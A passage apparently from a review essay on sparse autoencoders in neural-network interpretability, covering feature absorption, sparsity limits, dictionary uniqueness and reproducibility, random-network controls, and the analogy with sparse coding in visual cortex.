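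A dictionary with the atoms s and w needs two coefficients of 1 for "short" and one for any other S word, so the average sum of coefficients is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30. A second dictionary keeps s but replaces w with an atom of length 1 in the direction of s + w. This atom alone rebuilds "short" with a coefficient of 1.41, so the average falls to 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.27. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, in which the atom for "starts with S" is inactive for "short".

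In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption. They proved that every step along a continuous path from the first dictionary to the second lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction. (Their proof puts no limit on the atoms' length, so the saving is slightly larger than here.) They then trained SAEs on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version. When the more specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, there was still partial absorption, and the general atom became weaker when both features were present.

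More accurate inference does not fix this, because the sparsest code for "short" is the single atom in the second dictionary. In a model of V1, an atom should fall silent when another covers its part of the input, but that silence is a defect when someone uses the atom as a detector.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of this kind in Gemma-2-2B. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word and examined a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3. One atom responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". Another responded to variants of "short" and pointed slightly in the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S". Its overlap with that direction was only about a fifth of the first atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" atom's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the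 letter S, but had no significant effect if the probe's direction was first taken out of the atom. The "short" atom had therefore carried the information about the first letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with more atoms or fewer active ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main atom is completely inactive and a single other atom takes its place. Spelling is also easy to check because the correct answers are known. For a property such as deception, a monitor that relied on one atom could miss cases in the same way without anyone noticing.

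### How many causes at a time

Photographs support the assumption that causes are rare. Even principal components, which aren't chosen for sparsity, had heavy-tailed outputs on Bell and Sejnowski's natural images. Nobody knows how many features are present at once in a neural network's activations. Researchers usually treat the number of active atoms as a free choice that trades accuracy against sparsity, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct number and that choosing a lower one damages the dictionary.

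For example, suppose two perpendicular features of length 1 occur together in half of the inputs, each alone in an eighth, and neither in the rest, and an SAE may use only one atom per input. The correct dictionary, which has one atom for each feature, loses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.5. A dictionary with one correct atom and one for the sum of the two features rebuilds the pair exactly. It makes an error only when the feature without its own atom occurs alone, for an average of 0.06.

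Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a toy model with 50 perpendicular features, 11 of them active on average. They trained an SAE limited to five active atoms. Its atoms mixed features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. The usual plots of error against sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. Each atom included positive amounts of the features that tended to occur with its main feature, and negative amounts of those that tended not to. In a language model, an atom for French poetry might include a meaningless negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

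A limit of 18 also produced some mixed atoms but left many others correct, while a limit of five affected all of them. The SAE learned the correct features when the limit fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many atoms stayed wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. Makhzani and Frey had also lowered k during training, but they did it to avoid dead units.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the number of active atoms per token below which an SAE's atoms overlap much more with one another. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this number was about 200, and probes that used a few atoms also worked best there. Most published values of k are lower. In one Gemma layer, the overlap changed little over a wide range of higher values, so the measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding an exact optimum.

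The absorption study complicates this result. Its first-letter atoms were most accurate with 25 to 50 active atoms per token in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although Chanin and colleagues cautioned against treating these values as optimal. Different features may need different limits. At 750 active atoms per token, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some atoms and too low for others. If the number of features also grows over the course of a text, as Lubana and colleagues' measurements suggest, no single limit is right for every token. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each atom, which may explain why they handled high limits better than BatchTopK SAEs.

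### Causes that vary continuously

The slant of an edge can take any value, and an edge that keeps turning returns to its original slant. A circle of radius 1 in the plane can represent such a property, with each input as a point on the circle. The table shows how three dictionaries represent the point at 15 degrees.

| Dictionary | Number of atoms | Active coefficients | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
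| Two perpendicular axes, signed coefficients | 2 | 0.966 and 0.259 | 1.22 |
| An atom every 30 degrees | 12 | 0.518 and 0.518 | 1.04 |
| An atom every 15 degrees | 24 | 1 | 1 |

The two axes describe every point on the circle exactly with the fewest atoms, but they have the highest sparsity penalty of the dictionaries compared. The penalty is lower with 24 atoms than with 12, although there are no new causes. It keeps falling as the dictionary grows, because a point midway between two of the 24 atoms needs two coefficients of 0.504, and an extra atom there would replace them with one coefficient of 1. For the same reason, V1-like dictionaries contain many atoms that differ slightly in position, slant and scale, so the number of atoms does not measure the number of kinds of edge.

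The codes can also change abruptly. If atoms are spaced every 30 degrees and only one may be active, a point at 14 degrees uses the atom at 0 and a point at 16 degrees uses the atom at 30, so two almost identical inputs get codes with nothing in common. With two active atoms, the weights shift gradually as the point moves. Lubana and colleagues proved more generally that if an SAE reconstructs well but may use no more active atoms than the data have local dimensions (one, for a circle), some neighbouring points must get different sets of atoms.

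*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) keeps the tiling and adds a step that recovers the continuum. It treats the Gabor-like atoms as sample points in a continuous four-dimensional space of position (two coordinates), orientation and scale. An edge that falls between sample points activates a cluster of nearby atoms that together approximate it. An image patch usually contains several edges, so its code consists of several clusters in this space.

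The added step is a linear map from the sparse code to a smaller set of numbers. Chen and colleagues learned it from video by making the numbers change along paths as straight as possible, so that each frame's numbers are close to the average of those for the frames before and after. Their dictionary had 4,000 atoms for patches of 400 pixels, and the map reduced each code to 200 numbers. These numbers changed smoothly from frame to frame while the sparse code varied erratically, and Chen and colleagues could still approximately reconstruct the video from the 200 numbers. Atoms that the map placed close together were more alike in length and slant than atoms with similar pixels.

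*Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) shows the same idea using a code with only one active atom per input. The code discards how close two inputs are, and the linear map restores this information.

Language models appear to have continuous features as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a study by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of some concepts. Lubana and colleagues list seven studies from 2024 and 2025 that report rich geometric structure in networks' representations of several kinds of data. A circular representation breaks the assumption that each feature has a single direction, but not the assumption of addition, because its two coordinates can add to whatever else is in the activation. The days of the week are a natural candidate for such a representation, since Sunday leads back to Monday. An SAE could give each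 day its own atom, and a reader would then see seven seemingly unrelated features, because the code would not show that they form a cycle.

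## Whether the learned dictionary is the true one

An SAE that gives each day of the week its own atom may reconstruct the activations well even if the network represents the days as points on a circle. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is the true one. It also matters whether each input has only one code under the dictionary, whether the data allow only one dictionary, and whether the atoms describe the network or just the text that researchers passed through it.

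### One code per input

Take a known dictionary of atoms of length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign. This number is the dictionary's coherence. Donoho and Elad published a guarantee in 2003: if a code rebuilds an input exactly and has k active atoms, no other code with as few active atoms rebuilds it, provided that

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

If two different codes with k active atoms each give the same input, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. Atoms that overlap by at most μ can cancel like this only if there are at least 1 + 1/μ of them. So if 2k is smaller than 1 + 1/μ, two different codes cannot give the same input.

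In the three-atom dictionary, every pair of atoms has an overlap of absolute value 0.5, so μ = 0.5 and k must be below 1.5. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be. The smallest combination of atoms that cancels is d1 + d3 − d2, so d2 alone and d1 + d3 give the same activation. This combination uses three atoms, so the bound cannot be improved for this dictionary.

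For language models, the bound covers only small numbers of active atoms. A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence much below 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which makes this limit 1/48. Even for the best possible dictionary, the guarantee therefore covers only about 24 active atoms, fewer than published TopK autoencoders usually allow.

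The codes may still be unique, because the bound treats every pair of atoms as if it overlapped as much as the worst pair. Groups of 2,304 or fewer atoms in random directions are almost always linearly independent, so by the same subtraction argument their exact codes are unique up to 1,152 active atoms. Real SAE dictionaries are less favourable than random ones, since they often contain several atoms for closely related things. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.9 reduce the bound's guarantee to one active atom. SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and when a code only has to be approximate, swapping one of those atoms for the other adds little error.

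### One dictionary for the data

Learning the dictionary along with the codes is harder than finding codes for a known dictionary, because both the atoms and the codes are unknown. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the data still determine both. The solution is unique except that the atoms can be reordered, and each can change length or sign if its coefficients change to compensate.

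In the simplest case, every input uses just one atom, so the inputs lie on a set of lines, one per atom. Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds each input from one atom must have an atom along each line. If each input instead combines two of three perpendicular atoms, the inputs lie on three planes, and each atom lies along the line where two of the planes meet. Hillar and Sommer proved that this reasoning extends to any number k of active atoms out of m. They assume that no two codes with k active atoms give the same input, that the other dictionary also has m atoms and uses k at a time, that both dictionaries rebuild the data exactly, and that the data contain enough examples of every possible combination of k atoms. Under these conditions, any method that reconstructs the data has found the original dictionary.

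SAE training meets almost none of these conditions. Its reconstructions are not exact, and nobody knows m, the number of atoms in the true dictionary. Hillar and Sommer showed that (k + 1) times the number of ways to choose k atoms from m is a sufficient number of examples. For 16,384 atoms with 32 active, that comes to about 10^101. Google trained its Gemma Scope autoencoders of that size on 4 billion tokens. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, and Hillar and Sommer say that their counts leave room for improvement.

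However, more text would not satisfy the condition about combinations, because the word "short" never occurs without its initial S. The correct dictionary and the one with feature absorption therefore fit the data equally well, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the one with absorption.

The theorem's conclusion can hold even when its conditions are not strictly met. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed patches of natural images to half their dimensions before sparse coding. The atoms learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches produced Gabor patterns, so the compression had preserved the codes. This is encouraging for networks in superposition, which also represent sparse causes in fewer dimensions. However, the experiment used a fixed linear compression, and the researchers already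 knew what to expect from photographs.

### From causes to activations

Hillar and Sommer assume that the data are sums of atoms. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this of a network's activations. They suppose that a set of latent variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generates each image through some complicated function, and that the network computes another complicated function of the image. According to a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, the two functions combined are linear if a network trained to classify reaches the lowest possible loss and the data come from a particular kind of process built around clusters. The activation is then a weighted sum of the latent variables, and sparse coding can recover them if they are sparse enough. A 2026 version keeps the same steps.

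They also show the additivity directly. They added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with its activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the activation for the combined picture than the two separate activations were to each other. Adding the pixels gave no such advantage. Ten examples are few, but this is the right kind of evidence for the argument.

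The theorem offers limited support because its assumptions differ from the conditions in which researchers use SAEs, as Klindt and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It assumes as many latent variables as units, which excludes superposition, the case that calls for an overcomplete dictionary. It also assumes that the latent variables are dense and lie on a sphere, whereas sparse coding needs them to be sparse. And it applies to the layer that the final classifier reads, at the global minimum of the loss, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on middle layers of networks that have not reached a global minimum. The additive picture is also incomplete, because the sum of the directions for blue, red, triangle and square is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must therefore represent something more than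 that sum.

Shi and colleagues argue that applying a recovery theorem to a trained model requires showing either that the theorem's assumptions hold there or that its result still holds when they are violated. Finding a recognisable label for an atom is not enough to establish either. Theoretical results on SAEs are mixed. Siyu Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that one variant recovers the features if the activations follow a given model, while Cui and colleagues found that the best solutions of the SAE objective match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

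### Different random starts

The theorems do not settle whether an SAE has learned the true dictionary, but one can train the same SAE twice and check whether it finds the same atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares runs that saw identical data in identical order and differed only in their random starting weights.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares dictionaries from training runs that differ only in their random seed. Atoms have no natural order, so the paper pairs them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. It does this once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms, and counts an atom as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the similarity is at least 0.7 in each. For TopK autoencoders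 with 32,768 atoms on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the atoms were shared. For 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average run's atoms were not shared with any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched atoms were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The atom paired with it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses interpretable atoms that another run finds. On average, though, atoms found by more of the runs had better descriptions.

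Agreement fell with more atoms and more active atoms per token, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. This fits an earlier comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, trained with an L1 penalty, in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found a close counterpart for 94 per cent of atoms (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). Those dictionaries were also much smaller, with 3,072 atoms according to Shi and colleagues.

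Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE objective, which has many local minima, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses. Klindt and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that the cause is the one-pass encoder, which cannot do optimal inference and so falls outside the theory's guarantee of a unique answer. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, since the L1 autoencoders that agreed more also have one-pass encoders.

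### Making runs agree

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more reproducible, or to show that they already are in the respects that matter. Paulo and Belrose mention that Marks and colleagues got better TopK autoencoders by training two together with a loss term that forced them to align. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues found that autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output learned different atoms from each initialization, while those trained on local reconstruction, or on the output together with the activations of later layers, learned stable ones.

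Gerasimov and colleagues studied in 2026 what the unstable atoms contribute. As Shi and colleagues report it, the stable atoms carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms and had weak effects, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional part of the space in every run. For example, two dictionaries can each cover the same plane with two perpendicular atoms, with one pair rotated 45 degrees relative to the other. They then capture the same information with different atoms, so this kind of agreement is more useful for finding which part of the space matters than for naming each atom.

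Some of the reported stability between SAEs comes from how they were initialized. Brzozowski and Chung found that archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be consistent, agreed between runs because the runs shared the same deterministic starting point. With independent starts, the design gave no advantage in their tests. Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarities between atoms in SAEs for neighbouring layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

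Agreement between runs does not prove that the learned dictionary is correct. In the spelling example, the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with the absorbed atom from any starting point, so ten runs could all converge on it and all represent "starts with S" incorrectly. Disagreement is more informative, because two different dictionaries cannot both be the unique true one.

### Splitting and recombining

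Dictionary size raises the same problem in another form, because researchers choose it. Bricken and colleagues had already seen that one atom for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three atoms in a larger dictionary. This is called feature splitting. It could mean that the larger dictionary shows the same things in finer detail, like a microscope at higher magnification.

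Leask and colleagues tested that reading by asking whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, and inserted atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An inserted atom usually lowered the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity to every existing atom was below 0.7, so it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold relative to the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", and inserting all of them cut the error by almost 10 per cent. Atoms above the threshold usually raised the error when added, because they duplicated what the dictionary already represented, so they had to replace their counterparts instead.

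Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones have a more serious problem. Some of their atoms each resembled several atoms of a smaller dictionary, as if those had merged. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six atoms can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each picture. A dictionary of nine atoms can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each have a coefficient of 1, combining them reduces the sum of coefficients from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined atoms even if colour and shape are independent.

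One way to test whether a dictionary's atoms are combinations of simpler ones is to train a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, treating each atom as an input. A meta-SAE trained this way on the 49,152 atoms of a large dictionary had 2,304 atoms of its own and used about four for each input. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into atoms for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts also closely resembled the atoms of a 3,072-atom SAE trained directly on the network, so the larger dictionary had partly combined features that the smaller one represented separately.

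The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the atoms it analysed, so much of each large-dictionary atom is not a combination of these parts. Shi and colleagues add that they examined only the atoms' directions and did not run the network or intervene on it, so the test does not show which level of detail the network uses. Even so, the error in GPT-2 was still falling at 98,304 atoms, and the dictionary was not visibly complete at any size.

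Shi and colleagues recount an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the SAE objective favors splitting features even though the data have no fine structure. Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two atoms. A fall in the SAE objective as the dictionary grows is therefore not evidence that the dictionary captures more features.

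Some quantities may converge as the dictionary grows even if the atoms do not. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate a network's number of "effective features" from how evenly an SAE spreads its total activity over its atoms. They report that this number converges given suitable regularisation, which would make it possible to estimate how many features a layer holds without reliably identifying them.

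### Known features, missed

Training may not find the true dictionary even when the solution is unique in principle. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random atoms, with about 20 active at a time. By the argument about random atoms, exact codes are unique here up to 50 active atoms. They gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity, which nobody can do for a real network.

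A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to a learned one was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. JumpReLU autoencoders and Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, also recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, all four kinds explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

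The setting is hard, perhaps harder than a language model. A standard estimate is that recovering K active features out of N takes K log(N/K) dimensions, times a constant. Before the constant, that is about 100 here, and the experiment has exactly 100. For 100 active features out of 16,384 it is about 510, and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has. The artificial features were also independent and unrelated, which removes the absorption problem that real features bring. The experiment still shows clearly that explained variance hardly distinguishes a correct dictionary from a wrong one.

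### The network or its text

Even if an SAE found a unique, reproducible dictionary, the dictionary might describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders, with 64 atoms per dimension and 32 active, on the normal models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

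A language model then wrote a description of each of 100 atoms per SAE and used it to judge which tokens activated the atom. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In a further control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The interpretable atoms in the control may come from the sparsity of the text itself. Each position in a text holds one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which is a very sparse code. A random network turns each token into a consistent pattern, and an SAE can learn to detect that pattern. Heap and colleagues make this argument for a linear layer. If an input is a sparse sum x = Dz and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the output is (WD)z. The dictionary changes to WD but the coefficients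 z stay the same, so the output keeps the sparse structure of the data even though the layer has learned nothing. They also found that random networks can make data look sparser than it was.

Trained and random networks did differ in one measure, the range of tokens each atom responded to. In random networks, most atoms responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, atoms responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented something more abstract than a word. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that SAEs may learn something from trained models, but argue that average interpretability scores do not show it. In an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, a one-layer network with shuffled weights scored clearly lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also found a wide gap for their smallest models, which narrowed as model size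 increased.

Board games allow a sharper version of the test, because the correct description of each position exists independently of any network. Shi and colleagues summarise a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on written records of chess games. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the board from the SAE's active atoms, and scored 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one. Simple probes on the trained network reached 0.98, so the dictionary had captured much, but not all, of the network's information about the board. Chess notation seldom states where all the pieces stand, so little of the board position can be recovered directly from the text.

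### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, keeping the trained network and randomising part of the SAE. One baseline fixed the atoms at their random starting directions, and another fixed the encoder weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let the atoms move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives the figures they report for the comparison.

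| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of verbal descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single atoms | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. In thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a given starting point, so an atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training moves it toward. The strictly frozen atoms are a cleaner test, although the encoder and its thresholds still learn.

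Other measurements show a clearer difference between fully trained SAEs and those with frozen random atoms. When a classifier could use five atoms instead of one, the fully trained SAEs did 3 to 8 per cent better. Shi and colleagues also point to a test by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, in which the model has to name the recipient in sentences about one person giving something to another. Editing a few atoms to control the answer worked markedly worse with frozen random atoms than with trained ones. So training does improve the directions, but several of the usual scores barely reflect the improvement.

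Being able to describe a dictionary's features is an especially weak check on whether the dictionary is the true one. In a 2021 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to find a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT. People found one in 80 per cent of the sets for the network's own units, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. Sentences that strongly activate the same direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction.

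### Nothing recorded in advance

Olshausen and Field could check their model against the receptive fields of simple cells, which physiologists had measured independently of any work on dictionaries. Such measurements could contradict the model, as Ringach's later did.

The comparison was also lenient, because it matched the range of shapes in the dictionary against the range in cortex without testing whether particular atoms corresponded to particular cells. Two runs on photographs could learn edges at different positions and angles and match V1 equally well. By that standard, much of the variation between SAE runs might be harmless if the runs agreed on the kinds of atoms and their proportions. But people who use an SAE to test whether a model represents deception rely on individual atoms, so they need more than that agreement.

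No earlier measurements exist for the features of a language model, so not even their proportions can be compared. Bereska and colleagues note that true features are available only in toy models. Artificial data, like the sets of known components in the 1996 tests, show whether a method works when its assumptions hold. Chess and similar games provide correct answers for properties defined by their rules, and labelled examples provide them for concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Neither can confirm an atom that nobody expected, although the prospect of finding such atoms is what makes an unsupervised dictionary attractive.

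Researchers can already read the output of every unit in a neural network for every token, which is far more than physiologists can record from V1. The competing dictionaries all fit these outputs, so better recordings would not show which one is true. Evidence for one dictionary over another has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from how the later layers respond when an atom's contribution changes.

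## The argument from visual cortex to sparse features, premise by premise

Researchers treat an SAE's atoms as the units of a network for two kinds of reason. Some come from experiments on the network, such as raising an atom's coefficient and reading what the model then writes. Others rest on an analogy with V1. Sparse coding found patterns in photographs that resemble V1 receptive fields, and artificial networks seem to face a similar problem, so by analogy sparse coding should find the right units there too. Whether that follows depends on what makes a unit the right one.

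### Three senses of a natural unit

Units are natural in a descriptive sense if they give the shortest accurate description of the activations. An activation in Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, which takes about 18,400 bits at 8 bits each. If a dictionary has 16,384 atoms and 100 are active, listing the active atoms takes about 875 bits and their coefficients take 800, for a total less than a tenth as large. This total leaves out the dictionary and the reconstruction error, so the fair comparison is with other equally accurate descriptions.

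Units are natural in a computational sense if they are the variables the network computes with. Later layers respond to such a variable, and changing it changes the output in the way its description predicts.

The convergent sense applies to parts that different analyses agree on, whether these are SAEs trained from different random starts, methods with different assumptions, or SAEs of different networks trained on similar data.

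The same units need not meet all three standards. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, an atom for each combination of colour and shape gives a sparser code even if the network handles the two separately. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues compared an SAE trained to reconstruct activations with one trained to preserve the model's output and later activations. The reconstruction SAE had 593 atoms in a cluster around one high-variance direction, and the other had two. Disrupting that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the output, so most of the 593 atoms described something the network hardly used.

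Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels:

- some decoder can get information about the feature from the activation
- a decoder of a stated kind can read its value accurately
- the analysis has identified the feature's direction
- replacing the activation by its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway
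- the account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to

A short description can be excellent without reaching the last two levels, but the computational sense requires both. When analyses agree on a direction, that is evidence that they have identified the right one, although analyses that share a bias can agree on the wrong one.

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument from visual cortex runs as follows.

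1. V1 represents images by sparse atoms.
2. It does so because the causes of images are sparse.
3. Artificial networks learn from a world of the same kind, under similar limits.
4. So their activations are sparse sums of features.
5. So those features are the natural units for analysing the networks.

### Sparse atoms in V1 and sparse causes in images

The best support for the first premise comes from recordings showing that a small and mostly different group of cells in the upper layers of V1 responds strongly to each natural image. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings from cats, cells with overlapping receptive fields were nearly uncorrelated, as expected if cells compete. However, weaker responses also carry information, and none of the recordings shows one cell taking over another's part of an image.

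If the premise is true, V1 cells are natural units in both the descriptive and the computational sense, because each coefficient in the 1996 model stands for one cell's response. The convergent sense fits less well, because sparse coding, ICA and K-means all learn localized edges as atoms, but not the same set of edges.

V1 is an awkward precedent for SAEs. The natural unit there was the neuron, which physiologists were already studying. Taken literally, the analogy implies that the single neuron is also the natural unit in artificial networks, but researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons were so often polysemantic.

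Good evidence supports part of the second premise. Olshausen and Field learned their dictionary from photographs alone, and randomizing an image's phases removes its edges, so the structure sparse coding finds is a property of natural images. But an edge is part of the pattern of light, not one of the objects that caused it, so the 1996 result supports edges as units only in the descriptive sense.

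The word "because" is also doubtful. A brain that had to save energy would use few impulses for any kind of image, even if it lost some accuracy. The loss is small for natural images, but the need to save energy may be why the brain uses few impulses.

### The same kind of world, under similar limits

The strongest support for the third premise comes from vision networks that were not trained to resemble cortex. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014 and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in the deeper ones.

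In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features directly with recordings from human brains. They trained an SAE on each layer of six vision models and used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygenation, from eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each voxel, the smallest block of tissue that the scanner distinguishes, they found the SAE unit whose activity across the photographs was most similar. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average over a person's voxels was between 0.20 and 0.29. Units that matched regions known to respond to faces, bodies or written words responded to the same things.

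The average is more informative than the maximum because Mao and colleagues chose each voxel's partner from hundreds of thousands of units. A voxel also contains a very large number of neurons. The result shows that some SAE units and some regions of cortex respond to similar photographs, but it doesn't show that the cortex contains anything like the SAE's atoms.

Language models are further from V1 because their input is text, which is already a code written by people, rather than a scene. The fact that photographs have sparse causes is therefore no evidence that text does, and that claim needs its own argument.

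The claim about similar limits is the weakest part of the premise. V1 has many more cells than incoming fibres, so it is not short of neurons, but every impulse uses energy. A transformer layer has a fixed number of dimensions, and the usual training objective does not penalize activity in its units. The energy limit favours a code with few active neurons, whereas a shortage of dimensions favours overlapping features, each represented by many active units.

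Shi and colleagues report a similar argument from Elhage and colleagues, that superposition might be less favourable if a network used computation only for its active neurons, since it could then give each feature its own neuron without extra computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each input. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. If the prediction is right, a network under limits like those of the brain would need SAEs less.

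The part of the third premise that still holds concerns the convergent sense. Systems that learn from the same photographs may well arrive at similar features, as edge detectors suggest, but we can't infer from this which variables any one system computes with.

### Are activations sparse sums?

Klindt and colleagues give the best theoretical reason for the fourth step, but the theorem they rely on assumes conditions very different from those in which people use SAEs. The step therefore needs evidence from real networks.

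Some evidence comes from comparing two networks. Suppose both represent the same features but spread them over their units differently. The best match for a unit that responds to one feature may then be a unit in the other network that responds equally to three, including that one. The correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature. If superposition causes such mismatches, undoing it should make the networks look more alike.

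*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of the effect for a common measure, which compares networks by which pairs of inputs have similar representations in each. If two networks compress the same n features into m units through independent random projections, their expected similarity is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 units, two networks with identical features would score 0.09. Networks that share only some of their features but compress them less can score higher than networks that share all of them. In pretrained vision and language models, SAE codes were more similar across networks than raw activations were.

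The derivation assumes that activations are linear sums of more features than units, so it cannot show that real networks work this way. The comparison of SAE codes is more direct, but Heap and colleagues' results on random networks suggest another explanation, that two SAEs may reflect the same sparse structure in the input without either having found anything its network learned.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. In a vision transformer, pairing SAE units across the two networks gave higher correlations than pairing the networks' own units at both depths tested. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, it gave higher correlations in a deep layer but lower ones in a middle layer. Longon et al. suggest that features become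 rarer with depth, which makes superposition more common in deeper layers.

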